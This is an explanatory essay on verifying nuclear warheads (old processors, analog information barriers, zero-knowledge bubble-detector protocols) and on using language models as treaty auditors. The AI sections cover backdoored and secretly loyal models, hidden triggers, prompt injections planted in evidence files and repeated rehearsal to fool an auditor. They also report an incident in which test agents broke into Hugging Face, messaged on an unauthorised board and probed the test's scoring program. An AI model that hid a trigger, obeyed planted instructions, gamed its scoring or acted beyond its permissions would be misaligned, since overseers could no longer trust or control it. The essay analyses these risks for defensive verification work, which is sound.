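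Inspectors can look for a switch in the circuits instead of waiting for it to act. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* that the processor is usually the hardest part to check because it is the most complex. They compare gate arrays, general-purpose processors and single-task chips on cost and on how many functions they have that the inspection does not need. A general-purpose processor is usually the cheapest option for a small number of machines, but it has many unneeded functions, and a cheat could hide a switch in any of them.

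Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing its dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts electricity. Because they added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, the sabotage was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

Software is similarly hard to check. Anderson, Irvine and Schell, writing on information warfare, call proving the absence of a malicious artifice the most fundamental part of the security problem. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it ever behaves in a given way. Engineers can still answer that question with a proof for particular programs, especially short ones, but the proof helps only if the chip runs the program correctly.

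Cankaya sums up the position by quoting a statement that specialists still have "no accepted method" of proving that an electronic system is free of vulnerabilities. He attributes it to "one review", but links to a research article, *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016). The article proposes protecting warhead measurements without electronics or software, so its argument benefits if electronics look untrustworthy. But Kütt and Glaser, who kept the electronics, also say it has proven difficult to show that hidden switches do not exist.

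The quoted sentence describes what specialists have agreed on so far. It does not show that proof is impossible for every machine, and the prospects should be better for a very simple one. The National Nuclear Security Administration is more optimistic and considers warhead monitoring and verification technically feasible. But its evidence comes from two allies that could share secrets if a method failed, whereas Kütt and Glaser ask for a machine that would satisfy a host and an inspector who distrust each other.

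### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser looked for a processor simple enough to understand and so old that nobody would have had a reason to rig it. Their prototype is an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, with a 6502 processor. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a larger replica of it transistor by transistor.

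The 6502's designers in the 1970s had no idea anyone would use it to inspect warheads. Kütt and Glaser consider it implausible that the chip contains an unnoticed flaw, accidental or deliberate, that could defeat an inspection system. The chip's limited computing power also makes it hard to hide extra software. The whole inspection program takes up about 4,000 bytes, roughly two pages of plain text.

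Like TRIS, the machine uses the template method with a sodium iodide detector. A custom-made card measures the pulse from each gamma ray, and the 6502 sorts the pulses into 256 channels. To calibrate the energy scale, the machine uses a known peak from thorium in welding rods wrapped around the detector. The measurement ends after 262,144 gamma rays, at an expected rate of about 2,000 per second. Kütt and Glaser give the time as two to three minutes.

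The 6502 then combines the channels into 12 bands and performs a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the item's count in band i and Tᵢ is the template's. For example, if the template has 20,000 counts in a band and the item has 21,000, that band adds 1,000²/20,000 = 50 to the total. The item passes if the total is below an agreed threshold, which was 100 in the demonstration.

Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine item. The fake was the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added further from the detector. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. This shows that a very old processor can do the calculation and detect a small difference in radiation. The test did not involve plutonium or uranium, and nobody tried to fool the machine.

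The prototype stops after a fixed number of gamma rays rather than a fixed time, so an inspector could learn something secret by timing the measurement. An object that produced 1,000 counts per second would take more than four minutes to measure instead of two. A fixed delay before the result appears would solve this. The argument from age also doesn't cover the whole machine, since the team designed the card that processes the pulses and bought a commercial module for the detector's high voltage.

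A host could cheat by hiding a modern chip in an old package. Glaser and Kutt (2018) estimate in *Vintage Verification* that the features on the 6502 processor are about 600 times larger than those on modern chips. If transistors shrank in proportion, more than a billion would fit in the area of the original chip. This would leave plenty of room for a working copy of the 6502 and a hidden program, and the chip would pass every functional test.

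Kütt and Glaser propose two checks against this. Inspectors could image the chip with a high-resolution X-ray microscope and compare it with the known circuit, which should make a modern substitute obvious, or they could confirm the age or origin of the parts directly. Inspectors could also open a random sample of the chips and look at the circuits.

This works well against a crude substitution but is less convincing against a newly made 6502 with the right layout and altered dopants, because that chip might look identical to an unaltered one. Manufacturers still produce 6502s, so the model number alone does not prove that a chip is old. Both checks were still plans when Kütt and Glaser published.

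### Five hundred parts and no processor

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes an information barrier with no processor. It has about 500 separate components, mostly common parts such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, each around a centimetre in size. An inspector can X-ray them, cut them open or test them individually. A digital chip may contain millions of components with features of around 50 nanometres, much too small to see with X-ray imaging.

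The machine sends short bursts of neutrons through the object. Fast neutrons reach the detector before slow ones, so a neutron's arrival time shows its energy, and different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies. Kowitt and colleagues' circuit lets signals through only during time windows that both sides agreed on beforehand, and it shows the count on a row of small lights. Only 15 of the components carry the complete detector signal, so the host knows where to look for a leak.

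In a trial at an American national laboratory, plates of highly enriched uranium represented the genuine item and plates of depleted uranium represented the fake. The circuit distinguished them using the counts from two time windows. Because these counts could reveal something about a real warhead, the team also disguised them by placing a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, a technique from zero-knowledge verification.

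Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still tamper with a component during manufacture or shipping. They do not say how many components the two sides should destroy for testing, how often to repeat the certification, or how to authenticate the detector, the neutron source, the cables and the high-voltage supply. The time windows are also vulnerable, because the operators set them with small adjustable resistors and check them with a digital oscilloscope, which they disconnect before the inspection. Even if every part was genuine, inspectors would need to know that nobody had turned the resistors after that check.

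### When each side supplies a part

The host and the inspector supply complementary parts of the latest version of TRIS. *Concept and Prototype of an "Asimov Box" for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) briefly describes this third generation as having a red side and a black side, but does not specify who supplies which part. The obvious division would give the host the red computer, which handles the secret spectrum, and the inspector the black one, which displays the result.

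The host would then worry much less about secret functions in the inspector's hardware, because the spectrum would never reach it. The inspector would gain less, because a rigged red computer could report a match for every item, and a black computer that worked correctly would display that result. The inspector would still have to authenticate the red computer, perhaps by choosing one at random from several that the host had built. Cankaya's proposal for AI avoids this problem because the inspector's own computers repeat the calculation, but those computers have to process the host's secrets to do so.

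Glaser and colleagues have applied the red-and-black arrangement to robots that take instructions through a language model, with the aim of stopping people from misusing them. Their device, the Asimov Box, is named after Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The language model is on the black side, where it turns the user's request into a sequence of commands for the robot's motors. The commands travel over a one-way link to the red side, which never receives the request itself. The red side checks the commands against the rules and may amend them before the robot moves.

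The separation in TRIS prevents secrets from getting out, whereas in the Asimov Box it prevents persuasion from reaching the red side. A user might convince the language model that a dangerous action is part of a film, but the red side would receive only the commands.

In one demonstration, a robot receives the request "Put the metal cube in the shipping container". The cube may be aluminium, which is harmless, or uranium. The checking program, KnowDanger, first lists the plausible interpretations, using a statistical method meant to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If uncertainty remains, the program can order a physical test if the result is likely to be worth the effort. The robot could weigh the cube or hold a Geiger counter to it. If the program finds the command unsafe or cannot verify it, it silently drops the command.

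The 90% figure is reliable only if new situations resemble those used to calibrate the method, and a user who wants to deceive the box will look for situations that do not. Functional tests of a radiation detector have the same limitation. If the red side also uses a language model, inspectors cannot predict its behavior by checking it against a circuit diagram, as they can with a 6502. The robot's owner would also normally have sole custody of the robot, and could disconnect the box and let the language model control the motors directly. An inspector relying on the box would therefore need seals and repeat visits, much as for a radiation detector.

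## Authenticating and certifying an auditor that is a language model

An AI auditor consists of a language model and the computers that run it. The host and the inspector can treat the computers like any other inspection equipment, with seals, X-rays and random selection. The model is a file containing billions of numbers. Both sides can check the file's identity far more easily than a circuit board's, but finding out what the model will do is much harder.

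### Ten copies of one file

Inspectors have to take a detector apart to find out whether it matches its design, but they can check a model by comparing hashes. If two files have the same hash, the parties can safely assume that every weight is the same. Each side can keep its own copy, and the inspector can repeat the check years later without relying on seals or knowing who has handled the file. The parties still need to know which file the processor has loaded, and they can rely on remote attestation for that only if they trust the chip's maker.

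They have to fix the prompt and the settings for choosing words as well as the weights, because changing either can change the model's verdict. A model file can also contain ordinary malware that runs when somebody loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists malware scanning among the first defences against this.

Selecting at random among copies of one model adds no assurance. A host that altered some of ten radiation detectors risked having the inspectors take apart an altered one. If the ten units are copies of one model, a hidden behaviour is in all of them or in none, so examining four reveals no more than examining one, and choosing a copy at random for the real audit poses no risk to the host.

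Choosing at random among ten *different* models would restore some of that risk. Suppose the host first commits to its records, and the inspector then draws one of ten models that both sides have accepted. A host with a backdoor in one model could use it only one time in ten. But the parties would have to examine ten models instead of one, and the weakest of the ten might be a poor auditor.

### Weights without a blueprint

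Microsoft describes a backdoor in a model as a learned conditional instruction. If a trigger phrase appears, the model does something the attacker chose. An auditor with such a backdoor might report no violation whenever a file contained a certain phrase.

A backdoor could also work against the host. For example, a supplier on the inspector's side could plant an instruction to raise a false alarm whenever the records show a particular training technique. The host would win its appeal, but the inspector would already have learned from the alarm that the host uses the technique. The host therefore has to examine the model for certification as carefully as the inspector does for authentication.

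Inspectors can compare a simple old processor with a known circuit diagram. They can also read every weight in an open-weight language model, but they have no equivalent design to compare the weights with. Training sets the weights automatically, and even the developer cannot say what most of them do.

Testing every possible trigger is hopeless. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. A trigger of five tokens therefore has at least this many possibilities:

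32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

Inspectors can often set off a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and found that a single token from it set off the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time. Another model was much less sensitive to fragments, and an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

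*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no efficient inspection can find a backdoor. Its example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate program but keeps a secret key, which lets it tell any customer how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the program approves the loan. In an AI audit, a host with such a key could get a clean verdict on a file by making small changes to it.

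Formally, the cheating trainer produces a classifier h̃ and a key k. For any input x, the key gives a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

x′ = Activate(x, k), where h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from a classifier that somebody trained honestly.

If inspectors can only submit inputs and see the answers, the trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier by using a digital signature, the cryptographic method that proves who wrote a message. The altered classifier changes its answer when the input carries a valid signature. Without the signing key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. An inspector who could read the program might notice the part that checks signatures.

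If inspectors can see the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the result only for two simple kinds of network, one built on random features and one with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers it uses. An inspector could detect this only by solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe, but have not proved, to be intractable, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions.

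*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to networks with many layers. The backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a different input to which the network responds almost identically. An attacker could use this to make an auditor treat a forbidden file like an innocent one. Unlimited computing power would not help an inspector much, because the honestly trained and backdoored models are statistically almost the same. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, any test's advantage in distinguishing the two models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 10% for a hundredfold compression.

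The proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers, and later layers in which small changes to the input have only limited effects on the output. Language models are not normally built this way. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention earlier work that extends undetectable backdoors to some language models, but that work relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far from practical. They add that one of the 2022 backdoors was weak, because someone without the key could manipulate the model even more effectively.

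The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor, but it does not show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable to someone who has the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some reason for optimism about backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. If the model learned to recognise the trigger from those examples, an inspector with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training, so a trigger too hard for the inspector to learn would also be too hard to plant this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

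However, the inspector would first need examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's result does not show how to find the first one. It also does not cover a supplier that edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers.

The parties could prevent tampering with the random numbers by generating them jointly and requiring the trainer to prove that it followed the agreed algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this workable in principle when the trainer contributes only computing power, though it takes considerably more resources than ordinary training. It is much harder when the trainer also contributes expertise, which is more likely for a capable auditor because somebody has to choose the data and the training methods.

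### How often investigators find planted behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI investigator could uncover hidden behaviours. They made 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a version and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

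The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation. The most effective tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a helper model write many different passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped less. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% against the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then been penalised in training for confessing.

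A certifier's task would be harder in one respect, because it would have to decide whether there was anything to find. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results give no rate of false alarms. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, though, and a stronger investigator might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, but in another exercise that year, access to the models' answers alone was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

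Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, looks for a narrower kind of backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers the behaviour. Models tend to memorise the training examples that plant such a backdoor. The scanner therefore gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, collects 510 continuations, and tries the text fragments that recur in them as triggers. When a trigger is real, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the input, and its output becomes more predictable and sharply different from normal.

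*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarm on 13 of them about 5% of the time. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which varies more than a fixed response.

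A backdoor trigger can also be a meaning instead of a specific phrase. For example, any statement that the year is 2028 could activate the backdoor. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that reconstructed such triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) search for hidden behaviours without assuming any particular kind of trigger. They take a second model they believe is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The second model learns how the suspect model handles ordinary questions but not the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts do not trigger it. They then run both models on a wide range of topics and rank the topics by how much the models' activity differs.

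One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The ranking scored 0.78 for this model, on a scale where 1 means the most relevant topics come first and a random order scores about 0.18. For a model with a fixed trigger phrase, it scored only 0.40, against about 0.17 for a random order. Haselhorst and colleagues had added a few topics close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to include some. The method also needs a clean model to start from, which is a problem for an inspector who distrusts every available model. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on their own backdoored model, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised its training examples.

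A secret loyalty, which makes a model favour one party, is probably the backdoor that should worry a treaty inspector most. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five standard questioning techniques never detected such a loyalty, even when the auditors knew the conditions that activated it. The techniques had some success only when the auditors also knew whom the model served. Treaty parties would have an advantage, since each could start by testing for loyalty to the other, but they might still mistake ordinary behaviour for loyalty. In tests with an automated questioner, 40% of conversations with the smallest disloyal model seemed to show loyalty to the party it secretly served, compared with 70% for the same model before tampering.

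Another possible defence is to monitor the auditor while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and detect when it is about to follow its hidden instruction. Without being given the trigger, they ranked a randomly chosen case of this kind above a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The parties could run such a classifier alongside the auditor and stop the session if it raised an alarm. However, the tests used models that researchers had backdoored themselves, and a supplier that expected this check could try to train its model to evade it.

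Because detection is this uncertain, the parties have good reason to use a model that neither had a chance to prepare. An open-weight model released before the negotiations offers some of the same reassurance as a processor from the 1970s. If somebody recorded the model's hash at the time, the parties can prove that they have the original file. But an old model will be less capable than a new one, and its developer may have planted a general backdoor for other purposes.

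### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A host can distort a radiation measurement with shielding or extra sources, but it cannot influence a detector with written arguments. A language model reads text that the host has written, which can include instructions. For example, the host could add a comment to a source file telling the auditor to ignore errors. This danger exists even if the model has no backdoor, because the model is useful partly because it follows written instructions.

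Rowstron's auditor also has to read the host's files, but his design has some partial protections besides the signed record. The host has already committed to its files, so it cannot adapt them to the questions. The inspector can ask questions intended to uncover planted instructions. If the auditor opens a file that the host left out of earlier search results, it can detect the omission and stop. Rowstron expects these measures to catch a cheating host with high probability, but none of his experiments included planted instructions.

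A host with a private copy of an open-weight auditor can also rehearse until a record passes. Suppose each rewrite of the record has only a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The host then submits only the successful version. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much persistence helps an attacker. The team tested 12 published defences against manipulation of language models, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

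Access to the model's weights would help both sides look for backdoors, but the same access would also help a cheating host prepare records to deceive the model. Keeping the weights secret would make that preparation harder, though at least one side would then have to trust a model it could not examine.

Model judges also make mistakes even when no one manipulates them. In Rowstron's tests, 18 of 63 answers changed between two runs that should have agreed. If each question has one correct answer, at least one answer in every changed pair was wrong, so at least 18 of the 126 answers (14%) were errors. The real figure could be higher, because unchanged answers could have been wrong both times. Rowstron believes the answers were mostly correct but did not check them all by hand. These questions called for judgement, as a treaty question about "military use" would.

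### When the auditor has tools

A detector can fail or give a false result, but an AI agent (a model that can run programs, search files or use a network) can also look for another way to complete its task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR said they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

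Those agents had cyberattack tasks and tools that an auditor would not need. But the incident shows the risk of relying on instructions to keep an agent within its task, especially when the agent is an auditor with access to a developer's most valuable files. A host would reasonably refuse to certify an auditor that could write to its systems or open a network connection.

The simplest solution is to give the auditor no tools. Ordinary software can feed it one document at a time and accept only a fixed set of answers. The auditor then cannot follow a lead from one file to another, which would make it much worse at examining a large codebase. As a compromise, Rowstron lets it list, read and search files, but limits the number of requests, such as to 50 per question. He also erases its memory after each session, so a malicious instruction cannot affect later audits. These restrictions are easier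 to certify than the model itself, because they need only a small amount of conventional code, which both sides can read.

### Fixed questions and shared tests

Fixed questions and answers protect the host's secrets, but they do not ensure that the answer is correct. They even help a cheating host prepare its records, because it knows exactly which question the auditor will ask.

The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on a large set of questions with the same meaning. The host would commit to its records before the two sides drew a question at random, so it would have to prepare records that could pass every version. Both sides would need to check beforehand that no version revealed more than the others or changed the rule.

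A jointly built test set can measure the auditor's error rate. Each side could also keep some of its own cases secret until the test, which would make it harder for a supplier to train the model to recognise them. But a test set cannot contain a trigger that only the attacker knows, and high scores on invented violations may be a poor guide to performance on real ones. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although the two groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. Some tools that helped on the easier models made the results worse on the harder ones.

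### Three auditors and a majority vote

The parties could also use auditors from several suppliers and accept the majority's verdict. Suppose there are three, each missing 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two miss the same violation is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

The first term covers the cases in which exactly two auditors miss the violation, and the second covers those in which all three do. The parties could choose a different rule. If each auditor also wrongly flags 10% of innocent records, independence gives these results:

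| Rule | Violations missed | Innocent records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor alone | 10% | 10% |
| At least two of three must flag | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three may flag | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| All three must flag | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The calculation fails if the auditors tend to make the same mistakes. If all three miss exactly the same violations, the majority misses 10%, just as a single auditor would. Suppose, more realistically, that 5% of violations are so well disguised that all three auditors miss them, and that the auditors' other errors are independent. Each auditor still misses 10% overall, but the majority misses about 5.8%, about twice the rate if all their errors were independent.

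Language models' errors seem to be strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were highly correlated, even across companies, among the larger and more accurate models, which are the ones the parties would most want to use.

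Asking the same auditor several times and taking a majority vote is worse still, because voting helps only when each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong. In one group of models in *AuditBench*, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts by ordinary conversation. A majority vote among three such attempts would succeed only about 1% of the time. With a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words, the same investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts. But on the hardest models, where inspectors would most need a different method, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

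A majority rule is more promising against planted behaviour than against honest mistakes. A supplier that had backdoored one of three models could not decide the verdict alone or use false alarms to pass on information about the host's records. An attacker would have to corrupt two models, and these would ideally come from countries that would not cooperate with each other. The rule offers less protection against a host that rehearses by testing rewritten records on all three models. The host would need to deceive only two, and a record that deceives one may deceive another.

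### What human review can add

People could review the records that the auditor flags, which would remove many false alarms and might reveal a planted instruction that had misled the model. But reviewers who can read the host's records may learn the secrets that the auditor was supposed to protect. The host might accept a small group of cleared reviewers who work in its building under managed access, or let reviewers see only the flagged passage. In either case, the agreement's dispute procedure would determine what happens when reviewers disagree.

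Reviewing only the records that the auditor flags cannot catch the violations it misses. Suppose a host submits 10,000 records, 20 of which are violations, and the auditor misses two. If reviewers also read a random 5% of the unflagged records, the chance that they find at least one of the two is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. For a 50% chance, they would have to read nearly 30% of the unflagged records, about 3,000 confidential files.

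## Zero-knowledge warhead verification

Human reviewers, AI auditors and information barriers all take in the host's secret, so someone must then keep it from the inspector. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the checker never holds the secret. Cryptographers introduced these proofs in the 1980s for mathematical statements. Since 2012, researchers at Princeton University, and later at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), have tried to use radiation to verify warheads in a similar way.

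### Marbles in buckets

Glaser, Barak and Goldston illustrate the idea with marbles in their 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Suppose Alice has two bags of 73 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
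2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the two buckets of any pair differ, he rejects the proof.
3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If each held 4,218 marbles, each now holds 4,291.
4. Bob counts both buckets and accepts the proof if the numbers are equal.

The procedure is complete, meaning an honest Alice will convince Bob. It is also sound, meaning a dishonest Alice will probably fail. If her bags held 73 and 70 marbles, she would need a pair of buckets that differed by three the other way, and Bob would leave that pair uncounted only one time in ten. The procedure is also zero-knowledge, because Bob learns only that the bags match. He sees the number 4,291 twice, but he can't subtract 4,218 because he never learns it. He does learn that a bag holds no more than 4,291 marbles, but Alice can make that worthless by choosing her random numbers from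 a wider range.

The protocol protects each party only if that party follows the rules. Philippe, Barak and Glaser point out in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that a prover who cheats loses the guarantee of secrecy. If Alice cheats and the buckets end up with 4,291 and 4,288 marbles, Bob learns that her bags differ by three. Similarly, a host that presents a fake warhead risks revealing part of a real one's design.

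They define perfect zero knowledge as follows. Let X and X′ be the secrets of any two items that satisfy the claim, and let Y be what the inspector observes. Then:

distribution of Y given X = distribution of Y given X′

This definition resembles Reinhardt and colleagues' description of the host's ideal for information barriers, except that it covers only items that satisfy the claim. A box with one green and one red lamp would also meet the definition, provided both sides could trust it. The Princeton researchers wanted a method that did not depend on that trust.

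### Topping up the detectors

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed comparing two objects without measuring either one's secret properties. Their 2012 version had relied on a hypothetical counter that started from a random value and kept only a few middle digits of each neutron count. They replaced it with bubble detectors, which need no electronics. A bubble detector is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid heated above its boiling point. A fast neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so a second exposure adds to the first.

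Glaser, Barak and Goldston had set out the steps in 2013, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*. With one reference warhead and one test item, an inspection would go like this:

1. The inspector picks the reference warhead at random from those on deployment, and the two sides bring it and the test item to the inspection site in sealed containers.
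2. They agree on N(max), the number of bubbles that a detector would collect with nothing between it and the neutron source.
3. The inspector announces the angle of the containers and the detector positions she wants.
4. The host works out how many bubbles each detector would collect behind a genuine warhead. In private, it preloads each detector with the complement, which is N(max) minus that number. It prepares two such sets and covers them, for example with black tape.
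5. The inspector decides which set to use with which item.
6. The source irradiates both items, and the two sides count the bubbles. If the items are alike, every detector should show about N(max).

The 2014 simulations used N(max) = 5,000. Suppose that, behind a genuine warhead, one detector would collect 1,800 bubbles on average. The host exposes that detector to the bare source beforehand until it expects 5,000 − 1,800 = 3,200 bubbles. Both numbers fluctuate, because neutrons arrive at random, and each follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson:

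Poisson(3,200) + Poisson(1,800) = Poisson(5,000)

The standard deviation is √5,000, or about 71, so roughly two-thirds of readings will fall between 4,929 and 5,071. If the warhead had a different design that let through enough neutrons to make 4,100 bubbles, the host would preload 900, and the total would have the same distribution. A reading of 5,043 is therefore equally likely for both designs, and the inspector could have generated similar numbers on a computer before the inspection.

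The preload has to be random too. If the host put exactly 3,200 bubbles in the detector every time, the only variation would come from the warhead's 1,800, and the standard deviation would be about 42 instead of 71. An inspector with enough readings could calculate the secret count from the spread.

Suppose the detector shows 5,300 bubbles. This is 300 more than expected from a matching item, or 4.2 standard deviations, and a matching item would give a reading that high only about once in 70,000 measurements. In 2013, Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated an array of 367 detectors. With that many detectors, at least one would reach 5,300 by chance in only about 0.5% of inspections. The item probably let through enough neutrons to make about 2,100 bubbles instead of 1,800, perhaps because somebody had removed some dense metal.

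A change that added only 70 bubbles would be lost in the noise of a single detector, so the inspector has to combine many detectors. In the 2013 simulation, with N(max) at only 1,000, the fake was a test object with its tungsten rings replaced by lead. A test that used 60 to 65 detectors and was set to wrongly reject 5% of valid items missed fewer than 1% of the fakes. The 2014 simulations included a smaller change, the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, or 7% of the total.

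### Why the inspector chooses at random

A host with a fake warhead could preload the detectors with the complement of the fake's counts. The totals would then come out at N(max), and nobody would notice. But the inspector also measures the reference warhead, and if both sets of detectors are prepared for the same item, the other item will fail. The host therefore has to prepare one set for each and hope that the inspector uses each set on the item it was prepared for.

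She does so half the time. If the host prepares new sets for each round and she chooses independently, the chance of catching the host at least once in n rounds is:

1 − 2⁻ⁿ

This gives 50% after one round, about 97% after five and 99.9% after ten, if a wrong pairing always shows up in the counts.

Repetition is slow, and an inspection of many warheads can do without most of it. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) consider a pool of n items that includes the reference. The inspector distributes n sets of detectors among them at random. With ten items and one fake, the set prepared for the fake reaches it only one time in ten. If a mismatched item still passes with probability β, the host's chance of escaping is:

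1/n + (1 − 1/n) × β

With n = 10 and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Presenting nine fakes is no riskier for the host than presenting one. With nine fakes, only the reference is genuine, and the host needs the one genuine preload to go to it, which again happens one time in ten. With five fakes, the inspector would have to happen to pick the one combination of five sets, out of 252, that hides the fakes. A host willing to accept a 10% chance of success would therefore do best to replace everything except the reference, so the inspector should repeat the test even when the pool is large.

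### Metal cubes and seven detectors

Philippe and colleagues tested the physics at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their stand-in for a warhead was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood. They irradiated it with neutrons of 14 million electronvolts (MeV) and placed seven bubble detectors behind it. To keep bubbles from overlapping in photographs, they exposed the detectors for about four minutes at a time and added the counts from ten exposures, which gave an N(max) of 1,191.

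One study compared a matching item with four fakes. Its statistic divides each of the seven detectors' deviations by the expected error, squares the results and adds them up. The total should be around 7 for a match.

| Item under the hood | Statistic | Chance that a matching item would deviate this much |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
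| One steel cube added | 133 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 18 | 1.3% |

The last fake is the hardest to detect. The parties would have caught it if they rejected any item below 5%, but would have accepted it if they had agreed on 1% to avoid false alarms. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeated testing or a tighter criterion for changes of this size.

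The experiment also shows that the method needs care. The detectors differed in sensitivity by 3.7%, or about 44 bubbles out of 1,191, which is more than the random spread of about 35, so the team had to measure and correct for these differences. They also had to correct for overlapping bubbles in the counts, which they made with a camera and commercial software and checked by eye on large prints. Reading the result therefore involved electronics. This matters less than in an information barrier, because after a successful match the detectors hold nothing secret, and both sides can check the count by a method they agreed on beforehand.

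The test items contained no nuclear material, and the team used one angle and one neutron energy. The team also made both the preloads and the fakes, so the test gives little evidence of how the method would stand up to a determined cheat.

### Telling isotopes apart

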